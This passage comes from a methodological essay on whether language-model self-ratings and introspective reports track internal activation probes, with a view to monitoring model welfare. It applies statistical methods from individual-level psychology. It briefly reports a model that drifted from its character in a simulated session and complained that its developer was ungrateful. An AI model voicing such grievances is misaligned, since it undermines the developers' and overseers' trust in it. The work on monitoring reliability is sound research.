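These associations across interviews also mix two levels, because interviews that start from the same question share a topic. Suppose half of the variance in each measure lies between questions, the question averages correlate at 0.8, and the two measures are unrelated among interviews on the same question. The overall correlation is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Some topics would be gloomier than others on both measures, but the rating would not help anyone tell which of two interviews on the same topic had the higher probe reading.

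The grouping by question also affects how likely chance is to produce a correlation as high as 0.40. If the more than one thousand interviews were independent, chance could hardly produce it. But if interviews on the same question were all alike, there would be at most 41 independent observations, and the largest of 57 unrelated correlations would typically be about 0.4. The real case is surely less extreme. Pure chance is also unlikely because positive emotions correlated positively with the ratings and negative ones negatively, and the correlations were similar in size for other Claude models, although those models answered the same questions and so are not fully independent evidence. Subtracting the average for each question, or resampling whole questions, would show how much of the 0.40 remains.

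The interviewer may also contribute. When Anthropic had some interviewers lead the model in a positive direction and others in a negative one, the average rating differed by 0.85 points. The probe readings also depend on how a question is introduced, and adding a sentence that attributed the question to Anthropic's model welfare team made them more positive. A friendly interviewer could therefore raise both the rating and the probe readings, even if the rating doesn't depend on the state that the probe is meant to measure.

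Anthropic came closest to studying individual cases when it examined the transcripts where the rating and the probes disagreed most. It found no clear trend and no cases where the model's output seemed to suppress an internal state, but said it would need to better understand how outputs and internal states are related to be confident of this. Anthropic also ran the probes on individual sentences in the model's answers, so it has many probe readings from the same interview but only one rating to compare them with.

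For a test closer to the situation a welfare monitor is meant for, Anthropic picked three long transcripts in which Mythos 5 had drifted from its usual character during a simulated therapy session. In one, it complained that Anthropic was ungrateful. When asked the interview questions at the end of these transcripts, the model gave more negative ratings than in the ordinary interviews. A conversation can therefore change the ratings considerably, so an average from standard interviews may not hold for an unusual conversation. But the transcripts already contained the complaints, and a model could give lower ratings just to stay consistent with them. The comparison has no probe readings, which would help to settle this.

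Anthropic's later cards do not compare self-ratings with emotion probes. The welfare assessment in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 has no section on the probes. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports an average self-rating of 4.41 from similar interviews.

### When two self-reports disagree

A small experiment with Meta's Llama-3.1-70B suggests that comparisons between whole conversations depend on how each conversation's ratings are summarised in one number. In each conversation, a user asked for a summary of meeting notes and then scolded the model for eight turns. The final four turns varied between conversations, from apology and praise to more scolding. After every turn, the model rated how it was doing from 1 to 7, and the rating was the average of the digits weighted by the model's output probabilities, as in Martorell's study. Later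 the model read pairs of complete transcripts and chose which had been "better to go through".

The sum of the ratings did not reliably predict which conversation the model chose. One comparison used the same turns in two orders, one ending in apology and praise and the other in scolding. For one wording of the insults, the ratings added up to 48.4 with the apology last and 52.8 with the scolding last, yet the model chose the conversation with the apology last almost with certainty. The last rating did not always predict the choice either. In another pair, the model preferred a conversation that ended on a rating of 1.29 to one that ended on 1.85.

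These few counterexamples come from three sets of conversations, so they don't show how often such rules fail. In about a third of the 84 comparisons, the model's choice also changed when the two transcripts swapped places. But the counterexamples matter for anyone who ranks conversations by average rating, because the reordered conversation would rank as the happier one, although the model chose the other when asked afterwards.

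When other models read the same transcripts, their choices matched Llama-3.1-70B's later choices in 122 of the 131 comparisons where both gave a stable answer. Those models took no part in the conversations, so Llama's choices may depend on what the text describes and require no access to its earlier states. Without activations from those turns, the experiment cannot show whether the ratings or the later choices are closer to those states.

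### What these designs can show about one conversation

To find out how ratings and probe readings change together during an interview with Mythos 5, Anthropic would need to ask for the rating at several points, preferably in separate copies of the interview.

The experiment with Llama-3.1-70B has repeated ratings but no probe readings. It can show whether ratings respond to events, for example by dropping after an insult, but not whether a probe would have registered the same drop.

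Schessl's data contain two measurements for every turn, a text metric and another model's judgement of the reply. Some of the conversations are long enough to analyse individually, with a median length of 35 turns and a maximum of 507. If turns were independent and there were no true association, a correlation over 35 turns would have a standard error of about 0.17, about half the standard error over ten turns. The real error is larger because values persist from one turn to the next. But neither measurement is a self-rating or an activation, so even a precise correlation between them would not show whether self-ratings follow activations. Martorell and Bianchi recorded self-ratings and probe scores at every turn, but their conversations ended after ten turns.

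## Experiments: steering the state and asking the question

When the probe score and the rating both rise between turns 6 and 7, something else has usually changed too, such as what the user said. An experiment can hold these other factors constant. A researcher takes one conversation up to a particular turn, adds the rating question, and runs the model on this text twice, once normally and once with a direction added to the activations. The text is the same in both runs, so only the added direction can explain a difference in the rating.

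### Why a within-conversation association is not enough

Centring removes influences that stay constant during a conversation, but not those that change. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) makes this point about repeated measurements of people. For example, someone may be both more talkative and happier on days when they go to a party, even if talking has no effect on their happiness.

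In a conversation, the user's messages can be a common cause, like the parties. Suppose the cheerfulness of the latest message has a variance of 1 and adds equally to the probe score and the rating, each of which also has independent noise with a variance of 1. The two measures then correlate at 0.5 within every conversation, with or without centring. But if a researcher steered the probe score up by 3 points, the rating would not change. The rating would still help a monitor detect changes caused by the user's messages, but it would miss changes with any other cause.

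Rohrer and Murayama add that finding a causal effect doesn't require repeated measurements, because random assignment, as in Adolf and Fried's example of a drug and a placebo, gives the average effect. The effect on one particular person can't be measured, because that person either talks today or doesn't, and nobody can observe both. A language model can be run on the same turn with and without steering. Because the rating is calculated from the output probabilities rather than from a randomly chosen digit, the difference between the two runs is the effect of steering on the rating at that turn.

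### Steering the whole conversation

Martorell and Bianchi steered their eight models in this way at all ten turns of 40 conversations on everyday topics. They added the probe direction at every position of the text, including the question and the start of the answer, once towards the high end of the state and once towards the low end. For each model and state, they looked for steering strengths at which the model still wrote well-formed text. To check that each direction matched the intended state, they had another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read pairs of replies steered in opposite ways and choose which sounded happier (or more interested, focused or impulsive). It chose the intended reply in 63% to 97% of the pairs, depending on the model and the state.

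Eight models and four states give 32 combinations. The rating moved as expected in 25 of them, moved the opposite way in 2, and showed no clear change in 5. On the 0 to 9 scale, the average rise from the low setting to the high one was 2.1 points for happiness and 0.9 to 1.0 points for the other three states. The effect varied greatly between models. Steering for happiness raised that rating by 5.3 points in the smallest Llama model and by 0.04 in Gemma 4B, and steering Gemma 1B towards impulsiveness lowered its impulsivity rating by 4.6 points.

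Any disturbance of the activations might shift a rating, so the researchers also steered two of the models along 20 random vectors of the same length. The table compares the change in rating from steering along the probe with the largest change, up or down, from steering along any of the random vectors.

| Model | State | Change along the probe (points) | Largest random change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
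| Llama 3B | happiness | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3B | interest | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3B | focus | 2.77 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3B | impulsivity | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| Llama 1B | happiness | 5.17 | 2.61 |
| Llama 1B | interest | 0.70 | 3.83 |
| Llama 1B | focus | −0.03 | 3.96 |
| Llama 1B | impulsivity | 1.28 | 2.81 |

The probe beats all 20 random directions in only four of the eight rows, so the size of a change is weak evidence that the rating responds to happiness in particular. The direction of the changes is better evidence. By chance, about half of the 27 clear changes would have gone the wrong way, but only 2 did.

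Rohrer and Murayama point out that experimental interventions on people's psychological variables are often "fat-handed", meaning that they change several variables at once. Steering has the same problem. The happiness and interest directions overlap in all eight models (the cosine of the angle between them is 0.23 to 0.54), so steering towards happiness also raises the interest score, and a change in the happiness rating could come from either happiness or interest.

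### Where the steering has to act

A monitor is meant to detect the state the model was in while it wrote its reply, before it was asked for a rating. Steering the whole text can't show whether the rating depends on that state, because it also changes the activations during the question and at the start of the answer. So Martorell and Bianchi repeated the experiment in Llama 3B, steering only part of the text at a time. The entries below are changes in the rating, in points.

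| State | Whole text | Everything before the question | Only the latest reply | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.36 |

Steering from the question on produces 68% to 104% of the full effect. Steering before the question does almost nothing, except for focus, where it produces 29%. The earlier steering moved the probe score over the latest reply by 9 to 16 times its ordinary standard deviation, so its small effect can't be explained by weak steering. The model could in principle have used this shift, because attention lets each position in a text draw on the activations at earlier positions. In Llama 3B, the shift had almost no effect on the happiness rating.

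The experiment kept the text fixed, so it doesn't test whether the internal state can affect the rating through the model's own words. In an ordinary conversation, a happier state would probably lead to happier words, which would then be in the model's context when it answered the question. But anyone reading the transcript could infer the earlier state from the same words, so the self-report would add little. The experiment also covers only one model, whose happiness rating responds weakly to its own probe.

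These results also allow a rough estimate of how much the effect of steering varies between conversations. For happiness, steering the whole text of the 40 conversations had an average effect of 0.46 (95% interval 0.40 to 0.51). This implies a standard error of about 0.028 and a standard deviation between conversations of about 0.028 × √40 = 0.18. The average is 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so steering raised the happiness rating in nearly every conversation. For the other three states, the average is about five or more standard deviations above zero.

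This effect is remarkably uniform by the standards of the human studies, probably because most of it arises during the question, whose wording is the same in every conversation. The uniformity doesn't help someone following a conversation, because they can learn very little from the effect about the reply that came before.

### What the question does to the state

Rohrer and Murayama warn that people who report their good mood 100 times a day may change it by doing so. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation keeps such effects from building up across turns, but the question can still change the state the model is about to rate.

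Measuring this requires a fair comparison. The readings before and after the question cover different amounts of text, and any new message from the user will change the activations somewhat. The researchers therefore compared the rating question with the message that the user really sent next. In one copy the conversation continues with the question, in the other with the real message, and in both they read the probe at the position where the model begins to answer. The displacement is

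(average score after the question − average score after the real message) / standard deviation after the real message.

The median size of the displacement over the 32 combinations is 3.1 standard deviations. On average, the question makes the models score as less happy, less interested, less focused and more impulsive. A question about how long the last reply was has nearly the same effect:

| State | Shift after its own question (SD) | Shift after the length question (SD) |
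|---|---|---|
| Happiness | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Interest | −5.3 | −5.2 |
| Focus | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| Impulsivity | +3.0 | +2.7 |

So being asked about happiness isn't what lowers the happiness score. The reason may be that all of the questions require a bare number. The researchers derived the probes from replies in full sentences, and the probes may register the start of a one-digit answer as flat and abrupt.

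The rating question changes the order of the readings as well as shifting them. A constant shift alone would not harm a monitor, because if every reading fell by exactly 3, the happiest conversations would still have the highest readings. Without a rating question, readings at the start of two consecutive replies correlate at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state. The reading after a rating question correlates with the reading after the user's real message at only 0.00 to 0.17. The question also shrinks the spread of the readings, typically to a fifth of what it was.

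The rating is associated with the state after the question. On average over the eight models, and accounting for turn number, a probe score one standard deviation higher after the question goes with a rating 0.33 standard deviations higher for happiness, 0.27 for interest, and 0.09 each for focus and impulsivity. For probe scores read before the question, the four figures are between 0.02 and 0.11. Reading a single position instead of a whole reply does not explain the contrast, because a reading at the first position of the reply is associated with the rating about as weakly as the average over the reply. A shift in the state is also not enough to produce the association, since the probe scores are displaced just as far after the length question but have associations of only 0.01 to 0.07 with the ratings.

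Even the 0.33 may overstate how well the rating tracks the internal state. The model produces the digit at the position where the answer begins, so the probe may partly pick up the upcoming digit. Across all 32 combinations, the reading after the question explains an average of only 8.4% of the variation in ratings within conversations.

Changing the question to match the earlier state helped very little. When the researchers asked how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the model "felt while writing your last response", the association with the reading before the question rose by 0.03 to 0.05 for three states and did not detectably rise for happiness. The association stayed at or below 0.11 for all four states.

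The question doesn't completely erase the effect of the earlier conversation, though. When Martorell and Bianchi compared conversations at the same turn, the correlation between the rating and the reading after the question rose from 0.14 at turn 1 to 0.30 at turns 7 to 10. If the question had erased that effect, the correlation would not have depended on the earlier turns.

### Which state the rating follows

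A happiness rating should follow the happiness probe more closely than the probes for interest, focus or impulsivity. With four probes, a rating would follow its matching probe most closely by chance about a quarter of the time, or in 8 of the 32 combinations. Martorell and Bianchi found this in 9 combinations, using the readings after the question. In 10, the rating followed its matching probe least closely. A finer test that also uses the strengths of the associations finds a slight advantage for the matching probe, but it is too small to rely on.

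Llama 3B's focus rating is the most striking case. Steering along the focus probe moved it by 2.75 points, the largest effect in that model and far more than steering along any random direction did. Yet in unsteered conversations, the focus rating's association with the focus probe was only 0.03, while its association with the happiness probe was 0.67. An experiment can therefore show that a state influences a rating even when the rating barely follows that state in ordinary use.

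The two results are compatible because steering changes the internal state much more than it varies naturally. If steering the focus score by 9 of its ordinary standard deviations changes the rating by 2.75 points and the effect is proportional, a change of one standard deviation shifts the rating by about 0.3 points. For happiness in the same model, the shift is 0.46 / 9 = 0.05 points. Other influences on the rating can easily mask changes that small.

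A common influence seems to affect the ratings of different states. They tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.23, whereas the corresponding probe scores correlate at −0.10 before the question and 0.02 after it. The model's self-ratings also resemble its ratings of how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seems, with associations of 0.27 to 0.38. For focus, this association is stronger than the one between the self-rating and the model's rating of "the assistant", which is arguably the model itself. An alarm that uses self-ratings to detect an unhappy model could therefore be triggered by an unhappy user.

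Larger models did better on this last point. The gap between their ratings of themselves and their ratings of the user widened with size, and their ratings of different states became more distinct. But overall, the ratings did not become more specific to the right probe. The largest of these models has 27 billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently.

### Detecting an injected concept

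*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested a yes-or-no self-report rather than a rating on a scale. To obtain a direction for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In some trials Lindsey added the direction while the model answered, and in others Lindsey added nothing.

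A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept and reported noticing an injection before it mentioned the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the model could have inferred the injection from a word it had already written, such as "dust". Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the ordinary Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

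Lindsey's grounding criterion requires a report to depend causally on the state it describes, and these results show that it sometimes does. But a single report may reveal little. When the model misses four injections out of five, a failure to report an injection is almost uninformative. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model never gives a false alarm, a trial in which it reports nothing still has a 0.4 / 0.9 = 44% chance of containing one. In some failures, the denial shows the influence of the injected concept. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

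Positive reports look much more trustworthy, but this depends on how rare the real events are. No false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 3%. If an injection occurs once in 100 trials, the model detects a fifth of them and the false-alarm rate is 3%, then only 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0297) = 6% of positive reports are correct. If the false-alarm rate is zero, all of them are correct.

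The rates also change with the model and the wording. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusals gave many false alarms, as did models that hadn't been trained to act as assistants. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% with one. Only 2 of 50 answers with an injection suggested awareness of the injected concept.

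Models may sometimes fail to report a steered state because training has made them reluctant to answer. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) raised detection in open-weight models by 53% by removing directions associated with refusal, and by 75% by adding a vector trained for the purpose, with no meaningful increase in false alarms. So a low detection rate doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

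*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) gives a reason to doubt the positive reports as well. Two open models detected injections about 4% to 54% of the time, depending on the layer, again without false alarms when nothing was injected. But at many layers, an injection made one of the models as likely to say yes to a comparable question in the third person as to the question about itself, which suggests that the injection sometimes just pushes a model towards "yes". (Lindsey had found no such push in Opus 4.1 with unrelated questions.) Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a model can detect that something has changed without identifying what. An alarm based on this ability could prompt someone to look at a conversation but couldn't identify what was wrong.

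### How a change can go unreported

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) simplified the task so they could trace the report through the network. The model reads a text with ten labelled positions. They inject a concept at one position or at none, and the model must answer with that position's label or "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model cannot use its own words as a clue.

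Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the three models found the right position in 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for random guessing. In trials without an injection, they wrongly named a position instead of answering "none" 11% to 37% of the time. The labels made a large difference. Llama 8B's false alarm rate was 3% with the letters A to J in order, but 87% with the digits 0 to 9 in random order. These accuracies are somewhat favourable because the test used only concepts that had done well in earlier trials.

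Two groups of attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, were mainly responsible for the answers. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. When Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model mostly answered "none", even though the router heads still carried information about the position. A model's report can therefore be wrong even when the network contains the injected change and information about its location.

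This may also explain why reports work better for some concepts. For the concepts that the models located more accurately, the injected changes were only 8% to 22% larger inside the gate heads, by one measure, but the heads picked them up 20% to 80% more strongly. If the same holds for naturally occurring states, two conversations could contain equally strong states and still produce different reports.

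### Confidence: a state that exists before the question

For at least one kind of self-report, the state before the question does matter. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied whether models work out their confidence in an answer only when asked for it, or do so while answering and retrieve the result later. Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions, with a line break right after the answer and the request for a confidence rating further on. The researchers could separate the two possibilities because attention only draws on earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request.

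Steering the activations at the line break changed the stated confidence, but steering one position later did not. The researchers also replaced the line-break activations in a high-confidence trial with those from a low-confidence trial on a different question. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the trial stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence trials had no comparable effect, so the line-break activations carry information beyond the content of the answer.

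They then prevented certain positions from drawing on others. Cutting the final position off from the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of trials, no more than a control did. With a short prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed the token in about 21% of trials. This effect was partial, and it disappeared with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information took other routes. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model mainly retrieves a stored evaluation, though they don't claim that this is the only pathway. Similar results in a smaller Qwen model and a reasoning model make it less likely that the finding is peculiar to Gemma.

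This is the opposite of what happened with happiness in Llama 3B, where steering the entire conversation before the question changed nothing. The models and methods differ, so the comparison is loose. One possible reason for the difference is that a model can use an estimate of whether its answer is right while it is answering, but an ordinary chat doesn't require it to track how happy it is.

A stored state still doesn't make each report reliable. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, Gemma's confidence is higher for the right one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a later paper by Kumaran (2026), suggests one reason. In four models, stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was correct. The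 report may follow an internal state quite well, but that state is closer to a readiness to commit to an answer than to a judgement that the answer is right.

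## Time series from one conversation

A steering experiment shows what can change a rating, but not how closely the rating follows the probe score without intervention. To find this out, a researcher has to measure both many times in one conversation and analyse that conversation by itself, as psychologists since Cattell have done with single patients.

### Models of one case

In Cattell's P-technique, a researcher measures many variables in one person on many occasions and looks for a few underlying factors that would explain why some of the variables rise and fall together. *An investigation of the potential clinical utility of critical slowing down* used P-technique to find factors of depression in four people's daily answers to smartphone surveys.

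For a language model, the variables could be the ratings and probe scores for several states. If the ratings rose and fell together but the probe scores did not, the ratings would share some influence that has little to do with the probed states. Across all the conversations that Martorell and Bianchi analysed, the ratings of interest and focus correlate at 0.44, while the probe scores for the same two states, measured before the question, correlate at −0.02. This is much harder to check in a single conversation, because four ratings and four probe scores have 28 pairwise correlations, and ten turns are too few to estimate even one of them well.

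Factor analysis ignores the order of the occasions. An autoregressive model uses it, by predicting each value from the one before:

x_t = m + d · x_(t−1) + f_t,

where m is a constant, d is the persistence of the series and f_t is the part that the previous value does not predict. When x is an emotion, psychologists call d its inertia. If d is 0.5, half of an unusual rise is left after one turn and an eighth after three.

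A vector autoregressive model does this for several measures at once. For the rating r and the probe score x, it consists of two equations:

r_t = m_r + a · r_(t−1) + b · x_(t−1) + e_t,

x_t = m_x + c · r_(t−1) + d · x_(t−1) + f_t.

Here a and d are the persistence of the two measures. The coefficient b is the expected difference in the rating if the probe score was one point higher at the previous turn and the previous rating was the same. The coefficient c is the corresponding difference in the probe score if the previous rating was one point higher. The correlation between e_t and f_t matters most to a monitor. It measures whether the rating tends to be lower than predicted from earlier turns when the probe score is also lower than predicted.

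Martorell and Bianchi asked for ratings only in copies of the conversation, so the ratings could not affect later replies. A nonzero c in their data would have to come from something else, such as a remark by the user that lowers the rating at once and makes the replies gloomier a turn later.

The model has nine unknowns: two constants, four coefficients, the variances of e and f, and their correlation. But a ten-turn conversation has only nine steps from one turn to the next. The estimates would also be biased. By a standard approximation, a true persistence of 0.5 would be estimated at about 0.25 on average in a series of ten.

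Dynamic structural equation models combine such equations with a multilevel model. Each conversation has its own a, b, c and d, which the model treats as draws from a common distribution, like random slopes. It also treats each conversation's true average as unknown, and it can allow for measurement noise. With 800 short conversations, a researcher could estimate the average coefficients and how much they vary, but the estimates for any one conversation would still come mostly from the other 799.

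GIMME (group iterative multiple model estimation), a method by Kathleen Gates and Peter Molenaar, fits a separate model to each person's series. It then checks which additional path, say from the probe score at one turn to the rating at the next, would improve the fit for the most people. If the path would improve the fit for a large majority (often 75%), GIMME adds it to everyone's model and searches again. Once no remaining path meets this standard, it adds further paths to each person's model separately until that model fits well. It estimates the strength of every path separately for each person, so a shared path can be positive in one person and negative in another. Other people's data influence only the choice of shared paths, so every series has to be long.

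*When Average Isn't Good Enough* uses a simpler method that works with short series. Fifty-one patients each filled in eight weekly questionnaires. The researchers fitted a straight line to each patient's answers to each question, then grouped patients whose lines had similar starting points and slopes. The groups differed in well-being after treatment. Ten-turn conversations could be sorted the same way, for example into those where the rating and the probe score drift apart and those where they drift together. However, the groups depend on somewhat arbitrary choices. The researchers gave slopes three times the weight of starting points because they judged from plots that this separated the patients best.

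### Does one structure fit every case?

Some methods measure how far a group result departs from the individual ones. Von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, look for combinations of variables that vary about as much between people as within them. The analysis starts from two covariance matrices, one for differences between people and one for variation within them (averaged over people). It averages the two matrices, rescales the variables so that this average has a variance of 1 in every direction, and then finds the directions in which the two sources of variation differ most. Each direction gets the score

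(variance between − variance within) / (variance between + variance within),

which runs from −1 to 1. As a starting point, von Oertzen and colleagues suggest calling a direction ergodic if its score is between −0.1 and 0.1.

Suppose the rating and the probe score both have a variance of 1 between and within conversations, and their correlation is 0.8 between conversations and −0.2 within them. The two directions are then the sum and the difference of the two measures. For the sum, the variances are proportional to 1.8 between conversations and 0.8 within them, so its score is 1.0 / 2.6 = 0.38. For the difference, they are proportional to 0.2 and 1.2, so its score is −1.0 / 1.4 = −0.71, and neither direction is close to ergodic.

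Averaging the within-person matrices can hide differences between conversations that matter to a monitor. If the two measures correlate at 0.5 in half of the conversations and at −0.5 in the other half, the average is zero. If the correlation between conversations is also zero and the variances match, both scores are zero. The data would then be classified as fully ergodic, even though the average is wrong for every conversation.

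The ergodicity information index, by Hudson Golino and colleagues, does use the individual structures. A researcher estimates a network of related variables for each person and another for the whole group. The index then uses the compressibility of these networks to estimate how much information the researcher would lose by replacing all the individual networks with the group's. Networks from short series differ by chance alone, so the researcher would have to compare the index with the values that identical cases would produce.

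### How many turns are enough?

A study of one person can be statistically powerful, as Zuidersma and colleagues point out, because its power depends on the number of observations and not on the number of people. Ten observations are too few, however. Suppose the rating and the probe score correlate at 0.30 over ten independent turns. The usual method converts the correlation to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)) = 0.31,

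which has a standard error of 1/√(10 − 3) = 0.38. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.78. The conversation could have a fairly strong reversed association or a very good positive one.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30, a researcher needs about 85 independent turns. If both series persist from turn to turn, the number is higher. Schessl uses a formula by the statistician Maurice Bartlett for the effective number of turns:

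n_eff = n · (1 − ρ_x ρ_y) / (1 + ρ_x ρ_y),

where ρ_x and ρ_y are the correlations of each series with itself one turn earlier (the lag-1 autocorrelations). If both are 0.5, each turn counts as 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6 of an independent one, and 85 / 0.6 is about 142.

| Autocorrelation of both series | Turns needed to detect a correlation of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 142 |
| 0.7 | 249 |
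| 0.9 | 810 |

Because the formula multiplies the two autocorrelations, persistence in only one of the series does not reduce the effective number of observations. How much a series persists depends partly on how researchers construct it. In Schessl's data, metrics that accumulate over the conversation have an average autocorrelation of 0.91, compared with 0.17 for measures of how far the meaning moves from one turn to the next. Smoothing a probe score over several turns to reduce noise therefore also reduces the effective number of observations.

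Even the median conversation in Schessl's data, at 35 turns, would be too short to distinguish a correlation of 0.30 from zero. With no autocorrelation, the 95% interval would run from −0.04 to 0.58.

Waiting for more turns creates another problem, because these models assume that the process stays the same. *Inspecting Gradual and Abrupt Changes in Emotion Dynamics* calls this assumption problematic for people and cites studies in which a social stressor or a period of isolation changed a person's emotional inertia. Correlations can also change, and *Testing for the Presence of Correlation Changes in a Multivariate Time Series* (2018) presents a test for the point at which they do and applies it to the ratings of one patient coming off antidepressants. In a conversation of 142 turns, the user may have moved from discussing a bug in some code to complaining about the answers, and a single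 correlation would average over both.

Martorell and Bianchi's conversations are not stationary even over ten turns. The happiness probe score falls by 0.63 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10, but only by 0.17 between turns 2 and 10, so most of the drop happens between the first two turns. Leaving out the first turn would make the series steadier, but it would also remove a tenth of an already tiny sample.

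### Following people one at a time

Researchers have tested many systems that use phone data to detect when a psychiatric patient is getting worse. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, argue that most of these tests used the wrong comparison. A person's mood usually stays near their own average, and for some measures this average alone explains over 80% of the variance in the population. An algorithm can therefore look accurate by learning who is generally cheerful, without detecting any change.

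DeMasi and colleagues trained models to predict daily stress or happiness from location data, using data from 15 students in one data set and 31 university affiliates and relatives in another. They trained a separate model for each person and compared its predictions with always guessing that person's average, or their most frequent answer for yes-or-no questions.

| Prediction | Error of the personal guess | Error of the model |
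|---|---|---|
| Students: stress level | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Families: happiness level | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Families: stress level | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Students: stressed or not | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| Families: happy or not | 16.5% | 18.7% |
| Families: stressed or not | 25.2% | 23.4% |

The models clearly beat a guess that was the same for everybody, but none was significantly better than the personal guess, and four were worse. DeMasi and colleagues found that about 77% of the studies they reviewed did not report a personal baseline. They propose reporting "user lift" for each person, which is the error of the personal guess minus the error of the model.

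The same happens in the twelve-turn table of invented conversations. Predicting the probe scores from the ratings, using one line for all conversations, gives a typical error of 1.83. This is better than guessing the overall average of 5.5 for every score, which gives an error of 2.69, but worse than guessing each conversation's own average, which gives 1.12. So the lift over the conversation averages is 1.12 − 1.83 = −0.71.

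These were small groups from the general population. Patients with mood disorders may vary more, which would make each patient's own average a less accurate guess and easier to beat. *Practical approaches in evaluating validation and biases of machine learning* (2024) found that, across seven health data sets, the best simple guess was the user's last known value in four and the average of the user's past values in three. Untuned machine learning models sometimes did no better than these guesses.

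#### Control charts

A control chart, which engineers developed to monitor factory production, raises an alarm when a series moves too far from its own earlier level. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, describe the version that psychologists use most. During a baseline period, a researcher estimates one person's average and standard deviation. Each later rating y_t becomes

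z_t = (y_t − baseline average) / baseline standard deviation,

and the chart tracks a moving average of these values:

M_t = 0.9 · M_(t−1) + 0.1 · z_t.

The alarm goes off when M_t exceeds 2.40 × √(0.1 / 1.9) = 0.55. With these settings, if a person's state does not change, a false alarm occurs after 370 observations on average.

This design raises few false alarms but detects changes slowly. If the ratings shift by one standard deviation and stay there, then, ignoring noise, M is 0.10 after one observation and 0.19 after two, and it takes eight observations to pass the alarm threshold of 0.55. In a ten-turn conversation, such an alarm would usually come too late, and no turns would be left for the baseline. A single rating would have to be 5.5 standard deviations from the average to trigger the alarm immediately.

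The method works moderately well for people monitored over several months. Smit and Snippe (2023), in *Real-time monitoring of increases in restlessness to assess idiographic risk of recurrence*, followed 41 people who were coming off antidepressants after recovering from depression. Participants rated their restlessness five times a day for four months, and the first 28 days (140 prompts per person) served as the baseline. Restlessness passed the personal limit in 15 of the 22 people whose depression returned, and in 10 of those 15 at least a month beforehand. It also passed the limit in 5 of the 19 who stayed well.

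Those five false alarms are about as many as the settings predict. Smit and Snippe chose a limit that a stable person would cross after 318 days on average, so roughly a quarter of stable people should cross it over three months of monitoring. The share of correct alarms was as high as 15 out of 20 because more than half of the participants relapsed. If only one person in ten had relapsed, the same hit and false alarm rates would have made only 22% of alarms correct.

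Detecting a change early also depends on which rating is tracked. *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes* applied control charts to 1,474 sets of ratings from one man, whose depressive symptoms rose suddenly around day 127. The chart of his restlessness crossed its limit on day 51. The chart of how "down" he felt crossed its limit only briefly before the rise and did not stay above it until day 139. Nobody knows which of a language model's self-ratings, if any, would change first.

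Results for bipolar disorder are weaker. In *Predicting Affective Episodes in Bipolar Disorder Using Statistical Process Control Analysis*, Guth, Bittendorf and colleagues (2026) used location data from 28 patients over 10,213 days. Their target was to detect more than 70% of episodes and correctly classify more than 70% of healthy periods, but no measure reliably did both. They also report that Ludwig and colleagues, working with the same patients, found self-reported mood better than passively collected phone data at identifying a current episode. In Ludwig's study, limits set for each patient did no better than established clinical cut-offs applied to everyone.

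Schreuder and colleagues adjust the chart for circumstances, since a bad mood after a bad event is less alarming than one without a cause. In their simulations, this produced correct alarms up to 16 observations earlier without increasing false alarms. For a language model, one would instead adjust the rating for what the user has just said. But the simulated series had 300 baseline observations, far more than any ordinary chat provides.

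#### Early warning signals

Other researchers look at how a series fluctuates rather than at its level. According to the theory of critical slowing down, a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its autocorrelation and variance rise before it tips. In *Early warning signals based on momentary affect dynamics*, Wichers and colleagues found such signals in one person a month before a change in symptoms, repeating an earlier finding.

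Larger studies have been less encouraging. Smit, Helmich and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Slowing Down in Momentary Affect as Early Warning Signal*, collected an average of 524 assessments per person from 37 people coming off antidepressants. Only 32.9% of the people who had a recurrence showed the signals beforehand, though the signals were more common in this group than in people who stayed well.

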